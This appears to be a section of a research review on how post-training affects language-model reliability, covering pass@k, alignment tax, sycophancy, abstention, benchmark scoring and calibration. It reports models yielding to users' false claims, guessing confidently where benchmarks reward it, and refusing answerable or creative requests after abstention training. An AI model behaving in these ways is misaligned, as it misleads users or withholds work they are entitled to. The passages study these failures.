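Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured models' pass@k before and after RLVR. Their mathematics tests covered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts.

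The two curves can cross because pass@k rewards rare successes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

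Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 7B. On Minerva, RLVR increased both the number of problems the model solved almost every time and the number it never solved. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult US math competition, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model could not. In a test on only two problems, the base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions.

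Lucky guesses explain little of this result, although many attempts make them more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for 5 of 6 in AIME.

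*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with SFT using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same problems. With 256 attempts, SFT kept or increased the number of problems solved on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% and SFT 36.0% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts SFT scored 66.9% and reinforcement learning 55.2%. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts both had. A base model can therefore learn to solve more problems, and the narrowing of the range it can solve comes from how RLVR trains it.

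Newer work disputes that reinforcement learning must have this effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, meaning a planned selection or order of problems. Longer training may also matter. Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300. Its average accuracy per attempt on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5% to 78.1% and had not levelled off, though the gain could still come from greater reliability.

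For the models Yue and colleagues tested, the evidence for greater reliability is strong, and it matches the pass@k results for facts in the previous section. It does not establish a limit for larger models or much longer training, which they left as an open question. The dispute matters less for everyday errors than for research, because a user who asks once benefits from a higher chance of a correct first answer, and the base model's rare correct answers are useful only if something can pick them out from hundreds of wrong ones.

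### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is a loss of ability caused by alignment tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used the term in 2022 to describe how RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks. One was DROP, in which a model reads a passage and often has to count or calculate. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF stage greatly reduced the losses.

Later recipes show little of this loss on DROP. Between SFT and the end of RLVR, scores rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points in the four OLMo 2 models and the smallest Tülu 3 model, and fell by 2.9 points in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. These comparisons start after SFT, so they don't measure any loss that SFT caused.

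Olmo 3 shows a clearer decline, in factual recall. The table again lists scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think models reason at length before they answer.

| Model | PopQA | MATH | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
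| Olmo 3 7B Think | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 |

In all four models, PopQA scores rose during DPO and then fell by 1.0 to 6.6 points during reinforcement learning, while mathematics scores improved. Two of the models ended with lower PopQA scores than they had after SFT. Repeated runs of this test differ by only about 0.2 points, so random variation doesn't explain the drop. Longer training raised the 32-billion-parameter Think model's AIME score to 78.1% but lowered its PopQA score by another point, to 30.9%.

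The cause is unclear because PopQA counts an abstention as a failure, so the models may have lost some recall or may have declined to answer more often. The rewards covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and none directly protected factual recall. Ettinger and colleagues found that mixed training prevents some losses. When they rewarded a model only for following precise instructions, the quality of its chat answers fell, but it stayed high when they trained on all four kinds of task together.

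### Agreement with a user's mistake

A model may also give a wrong answer because the user has suggested it, which is a form of sycophancy. Jerry Wei and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with false sums. Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models rejected nearly all of the sums when no one gave an opinion, but endorsed them when the prompt described a user who claimed expertise and agreed with the sums. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) note in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* that this happened at every model size. The models could recognise the false sums, so these errors differ in kind from calculation mistakes such as a lost carry.

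Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested whether tuning causes such errors. They took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly, added a paragraph arguing for a wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to that option. The table shows the results for Natural Questions when the paragraph came in a separate user message.

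| Model | Base version switched | Tuned version switched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% | 84.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 84.3% |

Tuning also changed whose text had the most influence. All four base models switched most often when the false paragraph appeared in the assistant's turn. After tuning, three of the four switched most often when it appeared in the user's turn.

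The test partly measures how well models follow instructions, because the prompt told them to answer "based on the document", and a more obedient model would do worse. Han and colleagues also tried telling the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. This cut the rate of switching by 69% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-4o mini, but made little difference to the four open models, so the original instruction does not fully explain the switching, at least in those four.

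De Marez and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about tuning. They tested 56 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions with one true and one false option, and measured each model's preference for the truth as

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

A model that starts with a positive S changes its answer only if pressure from the user lowers S by more than its starting value. If S starts at 2, the true answer is about seven times as likely as the false one, and lowering S by 3 reverses the choice, but the same drop would not reverse it if S started at 6.

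How often the models changed their answers depended on the prompt's wording. Averaged over the models, 17% of answers changed when the user favoured the false option but was very unsure, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when the prompt cited an expert. Fewer than 1% changed when the prompt only described the user, for example as a professor, without favouring an answer.

On the same items, tuned models changed 16.3% of their answers and base models 23.3%. Tuning raised the median value of S by 10.75 before any pressure. Pressure lowered S somewhat more in the tuned models than in the base models, but usually not enough to cancel this increase. Tuning thus made the models more confident in the truth, but not measurably less responsive to pressure relative to that confidence.

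The benefit of tuning depended on model size. Under the kind of pressure that damaged each model most, the tuned version was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and in small models the harm from tuning was often large. The paired comparison used only 87 different questions across thousands of individual tests, so the overall figures are less certain than the number of tests suggests.

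The disagreement with Han and colleagues likely arises because one test used brief claims and the other used a paragraph of false evidence with an instruction to rely on it. Model size does not explain the disagreement, since their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tuning may make a model less likely to adopt a user's unsupported opinion but still leave it too likely to accept what a document says.

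Pressure over several messages can lead a model to give false answers even to questions it reliably answers correctly. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, first required each model to answer two wordings of a question correctly. A simulated user then contradicted the model, asserted a false answer confidently, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority. Eight small models adopted the false answer in 52% to 96% of cases. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the rate fell from 90% at 2 billion parameters to 55% at 9 billion. Other wordings of the pressure lowered the rates by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points in three of the models, so the percentages depend as much on the script as on the models. The study did not compare base and tuned versions.

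A model could adopt a false answer and still retain the correct one. Llama 3.2 3B adopted a false answer for 96% of the facts it could recall. When asked about those facts again, it answered only 8% correctly in the same conversation but 89% in a new one. The prompts for the same and new conversations differed slightly, but a stricter test on 46 of the model's errors found a similar gap. The model answered 16 correctly with the full conversation in view and 42 when a neutral exchange replaced it. A reasoning model based on Qwen 7B adopted false answers almost as often as the Llama model, but answered every one of those questions correctly when asked again in the same conversation.

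Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the conversation whenever a model changes its answer, asks the question again in two new conversations, and abstains if the answers disagree. Across two models, this reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of questions where the user's correction was true, right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the rule also discarded the user's evidence.

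## Wrong answers in place of no answer

A model that cannot recall a fact or work out a sum can abstain instead of giving a wrong answer, and how often it abstains depends partly on its tuning. If tuning makes a model attempt questions it used to leave unanswered, it can give more right answers and more wrong ones.

### Thirty-two models and five kinds of question

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for this effect in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested 32 models released from 2020 to 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve from the open BLOOM project. Fifteen of the models are tuned. The researchers also tested the matching base model for nine of those, three from the LLaMA 2 family and six from BLOOM.

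| Questions | Number | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams of words with 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Largest city within a given distance of another city | 2,341 | How little known the other city is |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 1,544 | Human ratings |
| Text tasks, such as rearranging a schedule | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change |

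The city questions come closest to factual recall. One asks for the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain. To answer it, a model has to recall which cities are near Altea and how big they are, then combine those facts.

To put the five measures on one scale, the researchers asked people how likely an average person would be to fail. The sum 24,427 + 7,120, which has one carry, scored 35 out of 100, and the sum of a 22-digit number and a 20-digit number scored 99. Finding the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scored 92, even though Toronto is famous.

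The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings, which they took from textbooks, exams and websites or modelled on them. The models gave about 4.2 million answers, which a program sorted into right, wrong and avoidant. The avoidant category is broader than abstention because it includes not only refusals and admissions of ignorance but also text that does not answer the question.

### More right answers and more wrong answers

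The tuned models were right more often than the base models and avoided far fewer questions. They also gave more wrong answers, because they wrongly answered many questions that the base models had avoided. Among the GPT models, avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, an RLHF model from 2022. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5 and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family but still clear.

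Zhou and colleagues also calculated wrong / (wrong + avoidant), which matches the hallucination rate except that it counts unusable text as abstention. They call this "ultracrepidarianism", an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. The rate was higher in tuned models than in base models and rose with pretraining compute. Larger base models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, so tuning is not the only cause.

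The LLaMA 2 and BLOOM pairs are the best evidence on the effects of tuning, because the two models in each pair share the same pretraining. Meta used human feedback to tune the LLaMA 2 chat models, while the tuned BLOOM models had only supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks. Avoidance fell in both families, so tuning can lead a model to answer nearly everything even without human raters who dislike hedging. The GPT models are harder to interpret, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the later ones.

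Accuracy fell as questions became harder for people. The number of carries predicted accuracy on sums for the GPT and LLaMA models, though not for BLOOM. The models also made errors on easy questions, except for GPT-4 on the easier science questions, where it made almost none. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty on any of the five sets, after a correction for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

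The researchers give "Add 3913 and 92" as an example of a simple request that a model may get wrong, even though it answers "3913 + 92 =" correctly. The sum is 4,005. Its tens digits add up to 10, just enough to carry, and its hundreds digits add up to 9, which carries only because of the 1 from the tens. Close carries like these cause trouble in much longer sums, but this sum would seem easy if judged only by its number of carries.

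If a model could detect which questions it was likely to get wrong, it would abstain more as questions became harder. Zhou and colleagues found only weak signs of this, for example in the last three GPT models on cities, anagrams and science questions. Wrong answers nearly always increased faster than abstentions. Users therefore had no range of difficulty in which they could expect a model either to be right or to abstain.

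### What base models did instead of answering

Much of the avoidance in base models was text that did not answer the question, rather than caution. The study's prompts were natural requests, which suit tuned models better. Base models were also very sensitive to wording, even for sums, and GPT-3 and the base LLaMA models could answer some easy questions only with carefully chosen prompts.

Suppose a base model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and produces unusable text for the other 50. Suppose that after tuning, it answers 40 correctly and 55 wrongly, and abstains on 5.

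| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of attempts that are right | Wrong / (wrong + no answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% | 38% |
| Tuned model | 40 | 55 | 5 | 42% | 92% |

The tuned model's attempted answers are slightly better than the base model's, but its hallucination rate is more than twice as high because it has learned to respond to the question. Such a rise does not show that tuning destroyed an ability to recognise hard questions.

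The tuned models admitted ignorance on a larger share of the questions they avoided. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, but the increase was inconsistent and far too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance. Their results are better evidence that developers had not yet taught the tuned models when to abstain than that the base models had known when to.

The change still matters to users, who can tell that a page of unrelated text doesn't name a city near Altea but may believe a wrong answer that names a real Spanish city of about the right size.

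The study covers no models released after 2023 and excludes models that use tools or reason at length before they answer. Among OpenAI's later models, the smaller GPT-5 reasoning model abstained far more than o4-mini, which shows that the trend was not inevitable.

### Whether people notice the errors

Zhou and colleagues ran a second survey to see whether users could make up for the models' errors. Participants looked at a question and a model's output and marked the output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to mark a wrong answer as correct.

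Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy sums or to a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On the other sets, they failed to catch errors reliably at almost every level of difficulty. They could tell which questions were hard, and the models were wrong more often on those questions, but participants did not reject more of the answers.

The researchers recruited participants online and paid them £9 an hour. Most were not experts, and a geographer would presumably have caught more of the wrong cities. But people often ask a model because they do not know the answer, so the survey may be close to ordinary use in this respect.

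### Why grading rewards guessing

According to Zhou and colleagues, tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. Kalai and colleagues see a similar pressure in the benchmarks developers use to measure progress. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

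In one example, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 40 of 100 questions without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 60, while the second guesses and gets one in ten right. The second model scores 46 points to the first's 40 and ranks higher on a leaderboard, despite giving 54 wrong answers. A separate hallucination test would reveal the difference, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests cannot outweigh the many main benchmarks that reward guessing. They want developers to change how those benchmarks score answers.

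Their proposal is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and deduct t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention still earns none. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it gains nothing, and at 60% it loses 0.6. In the example of the two models, the one that abstains keeps its 40 points, while the one that guesses falls to 46 − 54 × 3 = −116.

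The threshold can also vary with the use. A quiz player might accept t = 0.2, which deducts a quarter of a point for an error, while a doctor looking up a dose might want t = 0.99, which deducts 99 points.

### Objections to the penalty

The penalty works as intended only if a model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time will answer anyway and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. Developers can see this overconfidence in the score, but not how to correct it.

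The argument also shows what a benchmark rewards, but not how strongly that reward shapes a model. Raters who prefer confident answers would encourage guessing even if every benchmark penalised it. The marking scheme cannot explain everything that Zhou and colleagues found, because wrong answers also rose with size among untuned base models. When a fact was missing from a model's training text, grading can only change whether the model guesses.

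Long answers are also hard to grade. A biography may contain 20 true claims and 10 false ones, but a single mark would treat the whole text as either right or wrong. A grader could score each claim separately, but then a model could gain points by adding easy claims nobody asked for, or avoid penalties by leaving out the detail the user wanted.

Developers also have to adopt the change in scoring. Kalai and colleagues cite the *AI Index* report for 2025, which found that AI developers had been slow to adopt hallucination benchmarks. A company whose model guesses well has little reason to favour a scoring rule that would lower the model's ranking.

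### Teaching a model to abstain

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain by example. A developer asks the model a question several times, checks the answers, and writes "I don't know" as the desired answer if the model is rarely right. Kang and colleagues found that attaching this answer to randomly chosen questions instead does not teach a model which ones to decline.

Even carefully chosen refusal examples can teach a model to refuse questions it could answer. Models such as GPT-5 can recall many facts only after thinking, so this would happen if a developer chose the examples by testing such a model with thinking turned off.

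Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite method removed most of the unsupported claims in the biographies a model wrote, but the model refused about half the requests. It also mistakenly refused some requests for creative writing, which did not require it to recall any facts.

Reinforcement learning can distinguish abstaining from answering wrongly if abstaining has its own reward. For example, the GRPO algorithm, described in the section on preference tuning, compares several answers to the same question. If a model gives one right answer, three wrong ones and one "I don't know", a pass-or-fail reward gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to the rest. A three-level reward instead gives 1 to the right answer, 0 to "I don't know" and −1 to each wrong answer.

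| Reward | Advantage of the right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Advantage of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Separate reward for abstaining | +1.75 | −0.75 | +0.5 |

Training with the pass-or-fail reward makes both "I don't know" and wrong answers less likely, while training with the separate reward makes "I don't know" more likely. If the model instead gives four right answers and abstains once, the abstention gets −2 under either reward, so training discourages abstaining on questions the model can usually answer.

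The threshold for abstaining follows the same rule as the benchmark penalty. If a wrong answer loses c points, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. A developer can also give wrong answers 0 points and abstentions a small positive reward. If that reward is 0.3, answering has the higher expected reward when the model is more than 30% likely to be right.

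Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when all five of its answers earn the same reward. If it would otherwise always answer wrongly, it must already abstain occasionally before reinforcement learning can make abstaining more common. Refusal examples in the earlier fine-tuning can teach it to do this. But too many can make all five answers "I don't know", and reinforcement learning then can't correct the refusal, even if the model could have answered correctly.

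A grader that rejects correct answers makes needless refusals more likely. Yang and colleagues' automatic judge at first rejected about 20% of the answers that people accepted. With such a judge, a model that is right 90% of the time gets credit only about 72% of the time. If wrong answers lose 3 points, that is below the 75% threshold for answering, so training would push the model to abstain even though it is usually right.

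OpenAI's results suggest that training a model to abstain can prevent many wrong answers while losing few right ones. On SimpleQA, the smaller GPT-5 reasoning model gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only slightly fewer right ones. However, the two models differ in more than their training to abstain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Some developers reward a model for stating its confidence accurately instead of for abstaining, and others use signals inside the model to trigger a refusal. Later sections discuss both.

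### Accuracy and abstention in late 2026

By late 2026, leading models differed widely in how they handled questions they could not answer. In October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis updated the test of specialist knowledge described in the first section. For the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on this version, so its results are not comparable with those from November 2025.

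The net score on this test is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for two Google models and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same version of the test. In the table, "about" marks numbers calculated from the published ones.

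| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate of the four models but gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5, because it answers more questions correctly and has fewer left to get wrong. The published figures are rounded, so Fable's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Argon almost never gives a wrong answer, but it answers only about half the questions correctly.

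Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score deducts one point, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Applying the penalties for t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 to the same answers changes the models' ranking.

| Model | One point per error | Three points per error | Nine points per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | about 43 | about −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | about 13 | about −91 |
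| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 45 | about 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | about 42 | about 30 |

With a penalty of three points per error, Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models are too close to rank, given the rounding. With a penalty of nine points, Argon is clearly ahead. However, the models might have abstained more if their instructions had mentioned these larger penalties.

More reasoning may make a model more likely to answer. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at its medium reasoning setting and 11% at high. A low rate doesn't mean a model knows the answers. LFM3-1.7B, which has under 2 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions.

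Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues want. In its overall ranking of models, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the ranking simply adds the weighted figures, it can reward a top model for withholding a correct answer. If Fable 5.2 abstained on one more question in a hundred, and would have got that question right, it would lose 0.10 points for accuracy but gain 0.13 points because its hallucination rate would fall from about 57% to 55%. The net score does not have this flaw, because it counts wrong answers as a share of all questions.

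### Repeated easy questions

Zhou and colleagues found that models made mistakes even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, tested whether this was still true by giving 544 simple questions to 18 models without tools. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as the names or the layout. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

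Each model answered every question six times. The main score estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row, for 16 right answers out of 16. The score for one question is the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right, and the score for the group is the product of its four question scores. One wrong answer among the six reduces a question's score to one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible draws leave it out.

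| Model | Average accuracy | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, mathematics and symbol tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% |

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these scores do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general. They also kept a group of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. Individual people answered 90.8% of those original questions correctly, which is below the average accuracy of the 12 best models. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human score for 16 answers in a row.

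Most of the remaining errors have little to do with facts or sums. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects. Only three of the 136 groups test plain arithmetic. The mathematics and symbol tasks in the table also include sorting, editing text and following strict format rules.

Reasoning makes a large difference on such tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its score for 16 right answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and symbol tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on pictures. Small models sometimes reasoned well but still gave a wrong answer. The researchers found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different one.

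The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also made the most consistent errors. It got 92.4% of the questions right 16 times in a row. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, that figure would be only about 70%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, so asking one of them again would rarely reveal the mistake. Weaker models varied more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 84% of the questions right at least once in four attempts, but only 53% right all four times.

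The models often failed on only one version of a question. For the 12 best models, 61 to 85% of the groups with any failure had errors on only one of the four versions, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. A model that gets one version wrong therefore usually has the ability the question tests. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that whether a request succeeds can depend on details that seem irrelevant to a person.

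Almost all failed attempts were wrong answers (95%) rather than refusals (3%), and only 4% of the wrong answers gave no definite answer. The refusals came from safety filters on Anthropic's models, not from doubt about the answer. Counting the refusals as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%. The test included no base models, so it cannot show how tuning affected these results.

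Some wrong answers expressed doubt or offered alternatives. Kelly and colleagues used a language model as a judge, which classified 39% of failures by Anthropic's models as hedged in this way, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. With a second judge, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%. The researchers did not label the correct answers in the same way, so these models may hedge just as often when they are right.

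## Whether a tuned model's confidence reveals its errors

A wrong answer does less harm if the model shows low confidence in it, because a user or a program can then check the doubtful answers and rely on the rest. Researchers estimate a model's confidence from its output in three main ways.

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. This works well for a single letter in a multiple-choice test, but a free-form answer can be worded in many ways, which splits its probability among wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids this problem. If a model answers a question 50 times and names the same city in 35 of the answers, its confidence in that city is 70%. However, this takes 50 times as much computation per question. A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words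 such as "high", but the stated confidence is itself generated text and need not match the model's probabilities.

### Three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and calculate

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

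Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which is how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

Suppose a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and gets four right, then gives five more with 60% confidence and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. The table compares this with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers.

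| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

Giving every answer 60% confidence reduces the ECE to zero, because six of the ten answers are right, but the confidence no longer helps find the errors. Lowering the two original values to 80% and 40% also corrects the calibration, but it keeps the ranking. A change in ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether errors have become easier or harder to detect.

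### Multiple-choice tests before and after tuning

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. But accuracy and calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

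The best-known evidence that tuning damages calibration is a pair of plots in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* from 2023. OpenAI used part of the MMLU benchmark to compare GPT-4's confidence in each of the four answer options with how often that option was right. Confidence matched accuracy closely in the base model but much less well in the tuned model. OpenAI attributed the change to post-training as a whole, and the plots do not show which stage caused it.

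Newer open models show the same effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the ECE of six pairs of models on MMLU, using the probability each model assigned to each option.

| Model | Base | Tuned, without chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
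| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuned models were more accurate, by an average of 3.7 percentage points without the template, but worse calibrated in every case. The template accounts for about half of the increase in ECE in the two Llama models and at most a quarter in the others. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that removing the template eliminated most of a tuned Llama model's confident errors. The new results fit that finding and suggest that it is partly specific to Llama models.

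All these tests were multiple choice, so the results may not carry over to free answers.

### Free answers about facts and mathematics

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 free-form answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They tested Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and a harder one.

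Base models that answered directly, including models with less than a billion parameters, were well calibrated on both facts and mathematics. When such a model couldn't answer a question correctly, its sampled answers tended to differ from one another. Many tuned models, by contrast, were overconfident.

Written reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, even without tuning. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts reached other answers, so the level of agreement understated its accuracy. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems. The researchers found no underconfidence on the factual questions.

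They argue that a model can be calibrated only if it can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts to write. This is easier for the capital of France than for a long calculation whose result depends on the steps. As evidence, they trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' own distribution of answers to GSM8K problems. The models for which this was easiest were also the best calibrated.

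Agreement among sampled answers can also miss some of a tuned model's uncertainty. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the wording of a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. Sampling fifty answers to a single wording does not capture that variation.

### Why tuning makes models overconfident

Pretraining rewards a model for giving each answer a probability that matches how often that answer is right, which Kalai and colleagues used in their argument about base models. Suppose a type of question has two plausible answers, and the favoured one is right 60% of the time. The average loss is about 0.70 if the model gives the favoured answer a probability of 70%, and about 0.67 if it gives it 60%, so training moves the probability towards 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the same principle applies to the combined probability of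 all answers with the same meaning.

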